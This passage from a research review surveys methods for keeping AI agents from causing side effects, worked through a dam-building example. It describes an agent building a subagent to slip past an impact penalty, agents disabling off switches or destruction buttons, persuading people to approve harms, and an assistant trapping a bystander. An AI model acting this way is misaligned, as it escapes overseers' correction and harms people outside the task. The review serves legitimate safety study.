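Zhang, Durfee and Singh, in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, reverse the priority. Their agent may change a feature of the world only if it knows that the change is allowed. It proceeds as follows:

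1. It sorts the features into free, locked and unknown, and treats the unknown ones as locked.
2. It finds the best plan for each possible set of answers about the unknown features. If none of these plans would change a feature, there is no point in asking about it.
3. It chooses which features to ask about, up to a limit of k.
4. It plans again, using any features that the person has freed.

The third step uses minimax regret to choose a question. For each question it could ask, the agent considers the answers that would make it most regret not having asked something else. It then picks the question with the smallest worst-case regret.

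Suppose the council will answer about only four features. Dam A would change the village, the farmland, the road and the fishery, while Dam B would change the pasture and the fishery. If the agent asks about Dam A's four features, the worst case is that only Dam B was acceptable, and the agent loses 8 points. If it asks about the pasture, the fishery and any two others, the worst case is that Dam A was acceptable, and it loses 10. The agent chooses the smaller worst-case loss and asks about Dam A, even though the council is much more likely to allow flooded pasture than a flooded village. When the council refuses, the agent builds nothing, so the village is safe, but the agent has used its question without finding a dam it can build.

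A follow-up paper, *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020), avoids this waste by giving the agent a probability that each feature is free and letting it ask about one feature at a time. The agent keeps asking until it finds an acceptable plan that achieves the goal or proves that none exists. Asking about the fishery is useful because both dams affect it, so a no would rule out both. If the council allows changes to the fishery and the pasture, the agent can build Dam B without asking about the village.

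Both methods assume that the agent can predict exactly which features each plan will change, and that it can't learn anything about one feature from an answer about another. The calculation can grow quickly, since 30 relevant features could require computing about a billion plans. Zhang and colleagues tested their first method on 6-by-6 grids with ten carpets that the robot might not be allowed to dirty. They point out that shortcuts in the calculation may lead to worse questions but not to unsafe plans, because the agent still changes only what it has permission to change.

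Saisubramanian and colleagues object that such an agent stops when every plan has a forbidden effect, even though people might prefer the least harmful plan to none. Zhang and colleagues consider stopping the right result, because the agent then tells the person that it can't achieve the goal safely. This seems a good outcome for a dam, because it returns the decision to people before construction begins.

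Yes-or-no permissions are harder to defend because some changes, such as a haul road, are acceptable during construction but not forever. Zhang and colleagues suggest a category for such cases called revertible features, which the agent may change as long as it restores them by the end. They also assume a single user, so the council could permit the flooding of the village without consulting the villagers.

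### Learning a penalty from several kinds of feedback

People can tell an agent about side effects in ways other than answering questions about features. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024) combines several of them. A person can approve or reject an action, correct the agent while it works, rank two actions, or demonstrate a safe one. The agent can also use recordings of where the person looks. In some formats, the person says how severe the harm is too.

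The agent groups similar situations together and samples more from the groups where earlier feedback showed that its predictions were wrong. It then chooses a feedback format based on how informative that format has been, how likely the person is to respond and how much effort the response takes. After each round, it retrains a model that labels every action as harmless, mildly harmful or severely harmful. When the budget for questions runs out, the agent converts these labels into penalties of 0, 5 and 10, and plans using both the task reward and the penalties.

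In simulations, the method caused about as few side effects as the alternatives, or fewer. In a simulated city where the robot couldn't avoid all damage to grass, limiting the harm raised the average cost of reaching the goal from about 36 to about 49. The average was about 51 for an agent that knew every penalty from the start. A program standing in for a person gave most of the feedback, but the gaze data, used in an Atari game, came from recordings of human players.

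Anand and Saisubramanian assume that any feedback the agent gets is immediate and accurate. Both are unlikely for a dam, because damage to the fishery would appear too late and a council member who approves a design may know nothing about fish. Corrections worked well as a feedback format in the simulations, but they are unusable for an action like closing a reservoir's gates, because the agent must begin the harmful action before anyone can correct it, and by then it is too late.

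People could give feedback on a plan long before construction. For a dam, they could approve, reject or rank designs on paper, and engineers could attach forecasts of the effects. But the feedback would be only as accurate as those forecasts.

### Preserving what other people can still do

The people who give feedback may not be the people who suffer the harm. Researchers in symbolic planning have tried to include the second group directly. A symbolic planner represents the world as a list of facts, such as "the road is open", and each action adds some facts and deletes others. In *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues define three kinds of side effect in these terms:

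- A fluent side effect is any fact that the plan changes although the goal didn't require it.
- A goal side effect occurs when another agent could have achieved a goal before the plan but can't afterwards.
- A policy side effect occurs when another agent can no longer achieve its goal in the way it intended to.

Dam A might cut the valley road but leave the villagers a long mountain track to market. A planner would count this as a harm if it protects people's existing plans, since the villagers usually take the road, but not if it protects only their goals, since they can still get to market.

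To protect goals, the designer lists pairs of agents and goals, each with a weight. The planner minimises

Σ weight × (1 if that agent can no longer achieve that goal, otherwise 0)

Klassen and colleagues turn this into an ordinary planning problem with a total penalty to minimize. After finding a plan for its own goal, the planner saves a copy of the resulting state. For each other agent, it must then either find a plan by which that agent could achieve its listed goal from the saved state, or add the goal's weight to the penalty. It returns to the saved state before checking the next goal. The complete solution with the lowest penalty contains the plan that least blocks the other agents' goals.

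The main example is a small world in which a truck leaks oil on its way to a factory. Animals can't cross the oil, and the truck can clean up to three squares of it. An ordinary plan changed 17 facts about the world unnecessarily and blocked all three of the animals' goals. A plan that minimised changes reduced the 17 to 13 but still blocked all three goals. A plan that protected the animals' goals blocked only one.

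Planning time also rose, from half a second to 38 seconds. In a separate warehouse problem, tripling the number of objects by adding irrelevant ones raised the preparation time from under a second to about 50 seconds. A model of a real valley would contain a great many irrelevant objects.

The method can measure what the villagers could achieve with their own tools and land, whereas AUP measures what the agent could achieve with its machines. But it checks each agent's goal separately. If only one field remained above the reservoir, each of ten families could farm it alone, so the planner would record no harm to any of them. Klassen and colleagues acknowledge that they don't model several agents acting at the same time, or a series of later goals. A designer could partly fix this by treating the village as a single agent whose goal is for all ten families to farm, but only if the designer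 foresees the conflict.

### Quantilizers and worst-case planning

Limiting how hard the agent optimises can also limit harms that nobody has listed. Jessica Taylor proposed such an agent, the quantilizer, in 2016. It starts with a base distribution, a collection of plans that are fairly safe on average, such as the designs that competent engineers would draw up. It ranks them by its own score and picks one at random from the top fraction q.

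Picking from the top fraction can make any given plan at most 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution. So for any kind of harm, whether or not anyone has thought of it,

expected harm from the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected harm from the base distribution

Suppose engineers draw up 100 designs, and only the five that deliver the most water would flood a village. An agent that picks the highest-scoring design will flood a village. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 picks at random from the top ten, so it floods a village half the time, ten times as often as a random choice from all 100 would. With q = 0.5 the chance falls to 10%, but the plan usually delivers less water because the agent often picks a design from the middle of the ranking.

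The limit also weakens if the agent makes many separate choices this way. With q = 0.1, three choices in a row can multiply the expected harm by up to 1,000, so the agent should pick whole plans instead of individual steps.

How well a quantilizer avoids side effects depends on its base distribution. If engineers' designs often flood villages, the designs from a quantilizer that imitates them will too. A designer could build the base distribution only from designs that have passed a strict review, but avoiding side effects would then depend largely on the reviewers.

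Worst-case planning, also called pessimistic planning, approaches unknown harms differently. The agent keeps a set of possible rewards, or possible models of the world, and chooses

the plan π with the highest value of min over i of Vᵢ(π)

where Vᵢ(π) is the value of the plan if possibility i is true. As long as the truth is somewhere in the set, the result can't be worse in expectation than the agent's worst-case estimate.

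In the earlier example, the council may care only about water, or it may also care about the village. Dam A is worth 12 in the first case and 2 in the second, while Dam B is worth 11 and 9. The worst case is 2 for Dam A and 9 for Dam B, so the agent builds Dam B. It would do this even if it were 99% sure that the council didn't care about the village, whereas an agent that averaged over the two possibilities would then build Dam A.

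Pessimism can lead to paralysis, as critics often complain, but whether it does depends on which possible rewards someone put in the set. If someone adds a reward that values pasture so highly that Dam B scores −5 and Dam A scores −20, doing nothing, worth 0, becomes the best choice. If the set also includes a reward that gives a summer without water −8, the worst case for doing nothing is −8, and the agent builds Dam B again.

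In 2020, Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter studied an idealised pessimistic learner that can hand any decision to a human mentor. They proved that, under an assumption about its set of world models, a sufficiently pessimistic version will very probably avoid causing any kind of event that has never happened before. A valley's first dam is such an event, so this agent would presumably let its mentor decide whether to build it.

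### Protecting people's power to reach their own goals

In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), Heitzig and Potham give the agent no task of its own, only the objective of increasing and protecting people's power, meaning their ability to achieve a wide range of possible goals. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), they derive a revised version of this objective from a list of axioms, though they still choose some formulas for pragmatic reasons.

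The measurement starts with one person and one possible goal. C is the probability that the person will reach the goal, discounted for delay, given a model of how that person and everyone else is likely to behave. The agent doesn't try to guess which goal the person actually has. It combines all the possible ones:

individual power = log₂ Σ C^ζ

The sum runs over the possible goals, and Heitzig and Potham suggest ζ = 2. A person who can certainly achieve any of eight goals has log₂ 8 = 3 bits of power. Values of ζ above 1 favour reliable options. With ζ = 2, two options that are certain to succeed give 1 bit of power, while four options that each succeed half the time give 0 bits.

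The agent then combines people:

total power = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ × individual power)

This sum includes everyone affected, not only the user. The number ξ sets how much priority the formula gives to people with little power. Other formulas combine total power over time and across uncertain futures, and they score steady power higher than power that comes and goes.

With ξ = 1 and ζ = 2, the agent in effect tries to minimise the sum of 1/X, where X is the number of goals a person can reliably achieve. As an invented example that ignores time, suppose 100 villagers can each reliably achieve 16 goals and 1,000 townspeople can each reliably achieve 8. Dam A would reduce each villager to 1 goal and raise each townsperson to 10. Dam B would leave each villager at 16 and raise each townsperson to 9. The sums of 1/X are as follows.

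| | Do nothing | Dam A | Dam B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 townspeople, ξ = 1 | 131 | 200 | 117 |
| 10,000 townspeople, ξ = 1 | 1,256 | 1,100 | 1,117 |
| 10,000 townspeople, ξ = 2 | 157 | 200 | 124 |

Lower values are better. With 1,000 townspeople, the agent prefers Dam B, and Dam A is worse than doing nothing. With 10,000 townspeople, Dam A is best because the small gains for each townsperson together outweigh the villagers' near-total loss of options. Raising ξ to 2 makes Dam B best again.

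This is probably the most serious objection for anyone planning a settlement, because an agent whose objective is designed to protect people's power can still sacrifice a few people for the benefit of many. Heitzig and Potham prove that gains to k other people who each start with 1 bit can never make up for taking one person's last bit, provided that k ≤ 2^ξ − 1. With ξ = 1, this guarantee holds against gains to only one other person. Protecting one villager against gains to 10,000 townspeople would require ξ above 13. At that level the formula gives almost all the weight to the least powerful, so a small loss to one of them could block a large benefit to the town. The designer can settle this conflict by choosing ξ, but the formula doesn't determine which value is right.

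The measure could also serve as a limit on an ordinary task. Heitzig and Potham mention requiring that long-term human power never fall, but warn that no plan may then be feasible. In the version they analyse, the agent maximises softly, choosing better actions more often instead of always choosing the best. They do this because they expect the formula will almost certainly miss some aspects of power, and full maximisation might drive those to undesirable levels.

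Heitzig and Potham predict some behaviour that a dam builder would welcome, such as asking for confirmation before an irreversible action. They also predict that the agent would usually let people pause it but would often disable a button that destroys it, because its destruction would permanently deprive people of its help. It might give people false beliefs about each other if this helped them reach their goals. The evidence from actual runs is slight. In the 2025 paper, a simulated robot learned in all five training runs to fetch a key, unlock a door and move out of a person's way, without knowing where the person wanted to go. Heitzig and Potham call for tests in large environments with real people.

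### Who has to know about a side effect

These methods differ most in whose knowledge they depend on.

| Method | Who must know about a side effect before the agent can avoid it |
|---|---|
| Ranked objectives with slack | The people who give feedback or specify the harmful actions |
| Feature queries | The agent, which must predict the change, and the person who says whether it is allowed |
| Penalty learned from feedback | The people who give feedback, at the time they give it |
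| Symbolic planning | Whoever supplies the model and the list of other agents' goals |
| Quantilizer | Nobody, if plans in the base distribution rarely cause it |
| Worst-case planning | Whoever chooses the set of possible rewards or models |
| Human-power objective | Whoever supplies the model of the world and of people's possible goals |

Suppose nobody knows that the fish in the valley migrate past the dam site. The council can't mention the migration in feedback, and the agent won't ask about it because its model predicts no change. An agent using symbolic planning or the human-power objective would conclude that the fishers can carry on as before. A pessimistic planner might avoid the harm if one of its possible models included migration. A quantilizer would help only if the engineers' usual designs let fish pass, and dam designs usually don't allow for this.

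Sometimes people discover that a system lacks knowledge while it is in use and can still add it. Saisubramanian and colleagues describe a driving system that correctly avoided obstacles but lacked the information that it could edge forward to startle birds and then drive on. Developers later added this. But the planner would need the fishers' knowledge before construction.

More detailed models may also help when the person giving the order hasn't thought of a side effect but the model includes it. Klassen, McIlraith and Muise note in *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* that people have usually written symbolic models by hand for one task, with only the facts it needs. A model learned from data could include many more facts, so a planner could detect side effects that the user overlooked. But the user would also know less about what the model contains, and so might leave more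 out of the goal.

Klassen and colleagues also discuss an older approach in which the planner produces several very different plans and a person chooses among them. That person can reject a plan because of an effect the model cannot represent. In the valley, a fisher might point out the migration at once, but only if the council showed them a map with both dams.

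## What happens to these methods when the task itself is large

Even if the council has consulted the villagers and the fishers and the agent's model of the valley is accurate, the agent still has to change the valley a great deal, because no small project will supply the town. Researchers designed impact penalties for tasks that leave most of the world unchanged, and there are several formal arguments that the penalties fail on tasks that require large changes. The most general argument concerns changes that are common to every way of doing the task, and there are some workable fixes for this problem.

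### Which consequences are the point of the project

*Low impact*, an entry by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky in Arbital's online guide to AI alignment, considers an agent that cures cancer. Patients would notice that they were well, hospitals would lose income and the world's population would rise. Nobody would want the agent to prevent any of this. But if the agent shuts down a nuclear power plant, people want it to prevent a release of radioactivity. A general measure of change doesn't separate the welcome effects from the release. An agent that minimised total change might even undo the effect of its cancer cure by killing enough people to keep the death rate where it was.

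Water projects have welcome consequences of the same kind. Once the town has a reliable supply, families move in, gardens grow and land prices rise. An impact penalty can penalize the agent for all of these changes, as well as for the loss of the valley road.

The obvious patch, exempting whatever follows from completing the task, also exempts harmful side effects. Yudkowsky tests this idea on an agent that has to paint all cars pink. People will notice the colour, so that effect has to be exempt. But if the agent uses paint made of tiny self-copying machines, the damage they do later also follows from the painting, so it is exempt too. Similarly, if the task is to fill a reservoir, the exemption covers the flooding of a village.

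The causal model that Lindner and colleagues propose does better if the designer defines the goal as water in the town's pipes. The arrival of new families is then exempt because it results from the goal, while the flooding of the village still counts because it results from the reservoir, which is only a means. But this definition would also exempt harm caused by the water supply, such as sewage from a town that has doubled in size.

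Yudkowsky also considers counting only effects that are unusually large for the task. If the task is to paint cars pink, most methods lead people to notice, but very few use paint that copies itself, so only the copying would count. But the rule would also let an agent shut down a nuclear plant with a typical amount of leakage, which nobody wants. It would work badly for dams too. Most dams flood land and many block fish, so the rule would treat those harms as normal.

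People can use an impact measure to decide what to ask about, even if it can't separate good effects from bad. In the Arbital entry, Yudkowsky suggests that operators could approve a few expected benefits and have the agent minimise everything else. Alternatively, the agent could report all of a plan's large effects in order of size. Lindner and colleagues similarly suggest treating a high penalty as a sign that the designer should give feedback.

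With the four auxiliary goals from the valley, the report on Dam A would list changes of 8 points each for farming and the water supply, 6 for the road and 5 for the fishery. The report on Dam B would list 8 for the water supply, 2 for the fishery and 1 for farming. The council could cross out the water supply, and nobody would have to choose a penalty weight. This is probably the best use of an impact measure when people approve a project before construction. But each report covers only the listed goals, so it would omit the village. Yudkowsky also warns that an agent might gain from persuading people to approve effects they would otherwise reject.

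### How the range for the penalty weight closes

With those four auxiliary goals, Dam A was worth 12 points and had an average penalty of 6.75, and Dam B was worth 9 and had an average penalty of 2.75. Now suppose the project also causes changes that don't depend on which dam the agent builds, such as new traffic and the growth of the town. These add the same amount, c, to both penalties. The options are then worth

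Dam A: 12 − λ(6.75 + c)

Dam B: 9 − λ(2.75 + c)

Nothing: 0

When the agent compares the two dams, c cancels out, so Dam B beats Dam A whenever λ is above 0.75. But c doesn't cancel when the agent compares Dam B with doing nothing. The agent therefore builds Dam B only when

0.75 < λ < 9/(2.75 + c)

| Shared change, c | Builds Dam A | Builds Dam B | Builds nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | λ below 0.75 | λ from 0.75 to 3.27 | λ above 3.27 |
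| 3.25 | λ below 0.75 | λ from 0.75 to 1.5 | λ above 1.5 |
| 7.25 | λ below 0.75 | λ from 0.75 to 0.9 | λ above 0.9 |
| 9.25 | λ below 0.75 | Never | λ above 0.75 |
| 13.25 | λ below 0.6 | Never | λ above 0.6 |

Once c reaches 9.25, no penalty weight λ makes the agent choose Dam B. The agent either floods the village or leaves the town short of water. In general, some λ makes the agent choose the gentler plan only if that plan delivers more benefit per unit of measured impact than the harmful one. As c grows, the two plans' penalties become almost equal, so the plan that delivers more water has the higher ratio.

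If a project ten times as large has ten times the benefits and ten times the penalties, the range stays the same. The range closes when the shared change grows faster than the benefits counted in the task reward. This is more likely if a council's reward counts only litres of water than if it also counts the growth the council wants.

The small test worlds that Turner and colleagues used in 2019 contain a simple case of unavoidable impact. The agent earns 1 point for reaching a goal, which ends the episode. It can't pursue any auxiliary goal after that, so every route to the goal ends with a penalty of λ. Finishing is therefore worth 1 − λ, so an agent with λ above 1 never finishes.

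Armstrong and Levinstein thought many cases might have no safe range. If people notice that an AI has done something, they may report it, discuss it and change their policies because of it. A capable AI could predict some of these reactions, so any useful action might count as a large impact.

Searching for a safe λ can also be dangerous. Turner and colleagues suggest that designers can lower λ until the agent behaves usefully. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that the agent might do nothing through a million reductions and then act dangerously after the next one. Lindner and colleagues add that any fixed step size can skip the safe range. For example, with c = 7.25, a designer who starts at λ = 4 and keeps halving it gets no dam at 4, 2 or 1, and then Dam A at 0.5. This matters less if the agent only draws up plans, because people can reject Dam A before it is built.

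### Repairs for the closing range

Exempting the effects the task requires would remove c from both penalties, but someone would have to list those effects. Armstrong and Levinstein propose comparing only worlds in which the task succeeded. In their example, an AI recommends one of a thousand stocks, and people later announce whether that stock outperformed the rest. The penalty compares worlds in which the AI picked the winner with worlds in which a random choice happened to win. It therefore doesn't count getting rich as an impact, but it does count rigging the stock market.

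This only works if success is reasonably possible without the AI. In the valley, the baseline would be worlds where the town got its water some other way, perhaps from a dam designed by ordinary engineers. If those engineers would usually have built Dam A, the penalty for flooding the village would be small.

The designer could instead compare each plan with the least harmful way of doing the task. Dam B's penalty would fall to 0 and Dam A's to 4, whatever the value of c, and the agent would build Dam B at any λ above 0.75. Ranking the task above side effects, with a slack of at least 3 points, gives the same result. But in both cases the agent always builds something. Even if the least harmful dam flooded three villages, its penalty would be 0, so people would have to decide separately whether to build at all and whether repairing leaks counts as a way of doing the task.

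A firm cap on total impact can lead the agent to choose Dam B even when no penalty weight would. If the cap lies between the two dams' penalties, it rules out Dam A and leaves Dam B as the best option. The designer still has to know roughly how much impact Dam B requires.

Armstrong and Levinstein also recommend limiting the task reward to a level that isn't too hard to reach. Suppose the council gives no credit for more than 9 points' worth of water. Both dams are then worth 9, and the agent builds Dam B whenever λ is above 0 and below 9/(2.75 + c). This range narrows as c grows but never closes, and doing nothing remains an option. The limit works best if the gentler plan can reach it. With a limit of 10, λ would have to be above 0.25, and the range would close at c = 33.25.

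This last repair looks the most practical for a water project, because towns can often say how much water is enough. It is less suitable when people want as much of something as they can get.

### When doing nothing is dangerous

Inaction is a reasonable baseline for an agent that is still drawing up plans, but a bad one for an agent that already runs a power grid or a dam's gates. Starting the comparison earlier may not help, because the system may already have been running when the agent took over. In Lindner and colleagues' highway example, the agent may have taken over a moving car from a human driver.

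Suppose heavy rain is filling the reservoir, and the only auxiliary goal is farming below the dam. If the agent leaves the gates shut, water will pour over the dam and reduce the goal's attainable utility to 1. If it opens the gates in time, the attainable utility will be 9. The AUP penalty for opening the gates is 9 − 1 = 8, while the penalty for letting the flood happen is 0.

Dividing by the attainable utility under inaction, as the 2019 version does, can make this worse. The penalty is still 8/1 = 8 here, but if the flood would leave the farms with only 0.1, it becomes 8.9/0.1 = 89. The agent is therefore penalized more for preventing a worse flood. The Arbital entry describes a proposed penalty with a similar flaw, in which the denominator of a fraction could come very close to zero. An agent with that penalty would have put all its effort into reducing tiny chances of enormous penalties.

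Counting only losses would remove the penalty for preventing the flood, but also the penalty for avoiding shutdown. With rollouts, if the simulated agent stays idle after its first action, both simulated futures may end in a flood, so comparing them no longer shows whether the first action was careful. Lindner and colleagues suggest simulating the agent's current policy instead of an idle agent.

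They also suggest using a policy that experts know to be safe as the baseline, though they warn that designing one takes time and isn't always feasible. Designing one should be easier for dams and power grids than for many other tasks, because their operators usually have written procedures. If the procedures require opening the gates in heavy rain, the agent can do so without a penalty. However, the agent also isn't penalized for harm that the procedures already cause, such as leaving the river nearly dry every August.

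### When every action has a huge effect

Weather is chaotic, so tiny disturbances eventually lead to large differences. A truck driving to the dam site alters the air slightly and could change which storms occur months later. If the deviation measure compares the world in detail, almost anything the agent does counts as an enormous impact. Chaos therefore has the same effect as a very large c. Lindner and colleagues conclude that the agent will either do nothing or, at a lower λ, act with too little restraint.

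Yudkowsky's Arbital entry describes worse possibilities. If an agent will rearrange the atmosphere whatever it does, it might as well produce a hurricane where one would be useful. It might also build a weather-control system to keep its later actions from disturbing the weather again.

Better forecasting makes the problem worse. Yudkowsky warns that an agent could behave well in tests because its simple model shows most of the world as unaffected by its actions. Once it has a more detailed model, every action could incur the maximum penalty, so the penalty would stop influencing its choices. An agent that plans dams might run into this if its designers tested it on a map with 30 features and then connected it to a detailed climate model. Lindner and colleagues advise against solving this by weakening the agent's predictions, because the agent needs those predictions to avoid side effects.

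Armstrong and Levinstein's coarse variables leave out small differences. If the model records only the river's average flow, the position of each drop doesn't matter. But Lindner and colleagues point out that chaos can still affect coarse variables, such as whether it rains on a particular day. A more advanced agent might also change the variables it uses, and the designer would then lose control over how coarse they are.

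Comparing probabilities instead of single futures is a more promising remedy. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that makes breakfast for an unpredictable voter on the day of a very close election. The voter gets apricots instead of biscuits and, partly because of this, votes for Alice, who wins. They argue that the choice of breakfast shouldn't count as a large impact, because many small things could have swung the election. Similarly, drilling test holes may change which years the river floods, but if the chance of a flood is 10% a year with or without the drilling, its impact on flooding is zero. In 2021, Lindner and colleagues knew of no impact penalty that used this idea in practice.

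Ignoring unpredictable effects altogether would go too far. Yudkowsky asks whether an agent could then release poison as long as it didn't know who would be hurt. Suppose a leak will make 10 of the town's 10,000 residents ill, but nobody can predict which ones. Each person's risk rises by 0.1 percentage points, which looks negligible if the measure treats each person separately. If the measure also includes the total number of people who fall ill, it will show the 10 additional illnesses.

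AUP avoids some of these problems if the designer chooses suitable auxiliary goals, such as farming, because the exact arrangement of the clouds hardly affects how well anyone can farm. But goals drawn at random from a very detailed description of the world might depend on the clouds.

### Slow effects and small steps

Suppose a dam causes a fishery to shrink by 2% a year. The loss is about 10% in a five-year rollout and about 55% in a forty-year rollout. But chaos also has more time to produce differences that don't matter in a longer rollout. A designer who wants to include the fishery's slow decline therefore has to combine a long rollout with probabilities or coarse variables.

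Splitting a project into small steps doesn't let a single agent escape the AUP penalty. If the attainable utility of farming falls from 10 to 2 in one step, the penalty before weighting is 8. If it falls by one point in each of eight steps, the penalties also add up to 8. With the division from the 2019 version, the single large step costs 8/10 = 0.8, while the eight small ones cost

1/10 + 1/9 + … + 1/3 ≈ 1.43

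so the agent does worse by taking small steps. (This ignores discounting, which makes later penalties count for less.)

Small steps are more dangerous if each has its own allowance or a different agent takes each one. In the river with six dams, no single dam stops more than 20% of the original run of fish. If each town's agent were allowed to stop up to 25%, all six dams would go ahead, although together they stop most of the fish. The penalty would have to cover the whole river to prevent this.

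Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge that a series of low-impact AIs could have a large combined impact. They suggest making each AI indifferent to the existence and output of the others, but call this a patch for one particular problem. They also show how people could deliberately use several low-impact AIs to achieve something large. Suppose an asteroid is heading for Earth and a laser could deflect it. One AI calculates the laser's horizontal aim and another calculates the vertical aim, each on the assumption that the other is off. Under that assumption the laser would miss, so each AI's answer counts as low-impact, but the two answers together allow the laser to deflect the asteroid.

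This works only if neither AI can observe that the other is on. Two agents on one construction site would probably notice each other. The example also shows that limiting each agent's impact, as the agent itself measures it, doesn't limit what the agents do together.

Backup agents can cause a similar problem without any such trick. Suppose the council employs two agents, and each will take over the whole project if the other stops. Each agent predicts that if it does nothing, the other will build Dam A, so its baseline already includes the flooded village. Each therefore calculates that its own impact is close to zero. Yudkowsky, who credits this problem to Armstrong, adds that an agent might build its own backup to lower later penalties.

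The council could use a baseline in which both agents are off. But if a construction company would have built Dam A anyway, this baseline still includes the flooded village, so the agent can flood it without a penalty. Treating the company as inactive too would solve this, but then the designer has to decide whose actions belong in the baseline.

### Agents that build other agents

In 2020, Armstrong described another loophole in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*. AUP limits changes in what the agent itself could achieve, so the agent can build a second machine, called a subagent, and let that machine gain power instead. With the stepwise inaction baseline and no rollouts, the loophole works as follows:

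1. The agent assembles the subagent and programs it to wait for two steps and then do whatever helps the task. Meanwhile, the agent could still pursue its auxiliary goal as well as before, so there is no penalty.
2. The agent switches on the subagent. While the subagent waits, the agent's attainable utility still doesn't change.
3. The agent does nothing from then on. The penalty compares its action with a no-op, and its action is a no-op, so the penalty is zero whatever the subagent does.

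Rollouts in which the agent stays idle restrict the subagent to some extent, because they include what the subagent will actually do. Armstrong argues that the comparison effectively becomes an inaction baseline starting when the subagent is created. Under it, a subagent still lets the agent get around limits on gaining power, but not limits on losing it. If the agent gives its only pair of legs to an independent subagent, the agent can no longer reach its auxiliary goal, and the penalty rises. Armstrong concludes that subagents mostly neutralise AUP but not relative reachability.

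A dam builder would have many ordinary reasons to create something like a subagent, for example by hiring a contractor or installing an automatic gate controller. AUP might still penalise the loss of farmland while missing a contractor's growing control over the region's water. There is also no simple way to include every subagent in the penalty. Armstrong compares a subagent whose programming keeps it from pressing a button to a boulder whose momentum carries it past the button. It is hard to define what either "could" have done.

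In the comments below the essay, one reader argued that a robust measure would need detailed rules about responsibility, like those people use when someone's child breaks a vase. Turner replied that responsibility was a red herring and that there was already evidence that simple measures work in complex environments. His reply addresses the reader's argument better than Armstrong's, because it doesn't explain how AUP would count a subagent's power.

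Another possible repair is to drop the auxiliary goals and penalise the agent for becoming better able to do its own task. Building a useful subagent might then incur a penalty, because the subagent improves the agent's prospects for the task. But the penalty would still be zero whenever the agent did nothing, so a carefully timed subagent could escape it. This version also suits infrastructure badly, because it would discourage the decades of improved water supply that make a reservoir valuable to a town. Requiring approval for every contractor and controller in the plan is probably a better safeguard for a construction project.

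### Whose abilities the agent protects

An agent can take power away from people even if its own power stays constant. *When Empowerment Disempowers* (Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tests what happens to a bystander when an assistant tries to help somebody else. It measures each person's empowerment, roughly how much their choice of actions determines where they end up. Someone who can't move has 0 bits of empowerment, and someone who can reliably reach any of eight places has 3 bits.

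The tests took place in small grid worlds with a user, a bystander and an assistant. The user and the bystander each earned a reward for reaching a goal, and in some worlds they had to collect a key first. Both could stand on the goal square at once, so they weren't competing. The assistant didn't know their goals and learned only to increase the user's empowerment or one of three related measures of the user's options.

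In one world, boxes hemmed the user into a corner. The assistant pushed a box into a hallway, which gave the user more room but trapped the bystander. It could have helped the user just as much by stepping aside without pushing the box. It also left the box in the hallway, although it could have pulled it back.

When the assistant was restricted to pushing boxes and could not pull them, it helped the user less but harmed the bystander about as much. In another world, where the assistant could move any box from a distance and freeze the bystander for four steps, it learned to use the freeze. Under each of the four measures, the assistant significantly harmed the bystander in all four example worlds.

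Yang and colleagues then made 110 versions of the hallway world by moving the keys and goals. The assistant reduced the bystander's empowerment in 106 of them, or 96%. In the other four, the goal was in the hallway, so the assistant couldn't block it with the box. These figures don't show how often this harm would occur elsewhere, because the researchers designed the layout with a narrow hallway and a trapped user. But valleys often have bottlenecks too, such as a single road or a river that fish must swim up.

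The experiments didn't include an impact penalty, and AUP might not have prevented the harm. An assistant that can pull the box back loses little of its own ability when it blocks the hallway, so its penalty could be small while the bystander stays trapped. AUP would be more likely to penalise an assistant that could only push, because that assistant couldn't undo the move.

Yang and colleagues also tried having the assistant maximise the sum of both people's empowerment. In the 106 versions where the original assistant had harmed the bystander, the new one increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% and had no significant effect on it in the rest. The bystander's reward rose, but the user's fell significantly compared with the original assistant. In one layout they examined more closely, both people still did better than with an assistant that acted at random.

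The user's loss is a defect if the assistant is supposed to serve only the council, but an assistant meant to serve everyone in the valley may have improved. Heitzig and Potham's formula gives extra weight to people with little power, which a simple sum does not. Yang and colleagues expect their method to become difficult with more bystanders, because the assistant needs to know which actions are available to each of them. For the dam, it would need to know how each household farms, fishes and travels before choosing a site.

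## Controlled tests in grid worlds, games and software tasks

Yang and colleagues' hallway worlds are among many simulated tests in which researchers decide in advance what counts as a side effect, run agents with and without a safeguard, and count the side effects in each case. The earliest tests had a few dozen states and one thing the agent could break. Newer ones have billions of states, or use language models (programs that produce text and can also operate software) as agents.

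### The early grid worlds

The 2017 suite *AI Safety Gridworlds* gives an agent a visible reward for its task and keeps a hidden score that also counts the side effect. In 2019 Turner and colleagues used the same idea to compare attainable utility preservation (AUP) with relative reachability on five levels, four from earlier work and one of their own. The agent has at most 20 steps, and in each step it can move in one of four directions or do nothing. The hidden score adds 1 point for completing the task and subtracts 2 for causing the side effect. An agent that completes the task therefore scores 1 if it avoids the side effect and −1 if it doesn't, while an idle agent scores 0.

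| Side effect in the level | Similar mistake in a factory | Flaw the level can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Pushing a crate into a corner for good | Wedging a machine where nobody can reach it | No penalty for lost options |
| Bumping into a person who is pacing | Injuring a worker | No penalty for damage |
| Disabling the off switch | Resisting correction after painting vases the wrong colour | Ignoring gains, or missing delayed effects |
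| Rescuing a vase and putting it back on the belt | Building a car and taking it apart | Inaction baseline |
| Stopping a pallet on its way to a person | Getting in the workers' way | Starting-state baseline |

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) passed the off-switch level only when the agent could simulate the future. A version that learned by trial and error, without a model, disabled the switch. Turner and colleagues gave the planning agents a perfect model of each level and let them look nine steps ahead, which was a large advantage.

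These levels are most informative when a penalty fails, because the same flaw would probably show up in a larger project. Passing is weaker evidence, because each level has only one possible side effect, which happens immediately, and nothing is random.

### SafeLife

SafeLife, a test suite by Wainwright and Eckersley, builds on Conway's Game of Life, in which every cell of a grid is alive or dead and the number of living neighbours determines whether it comes alive, dies or stays as it is. Even simple patterns can develop chaotically. The agent walks around the grid and can create or destroy cells next to it. Otherwise, no cell is born or dies in the eight squares around the agent, so the agent can disrupt a moving pattern just by walking up to it.

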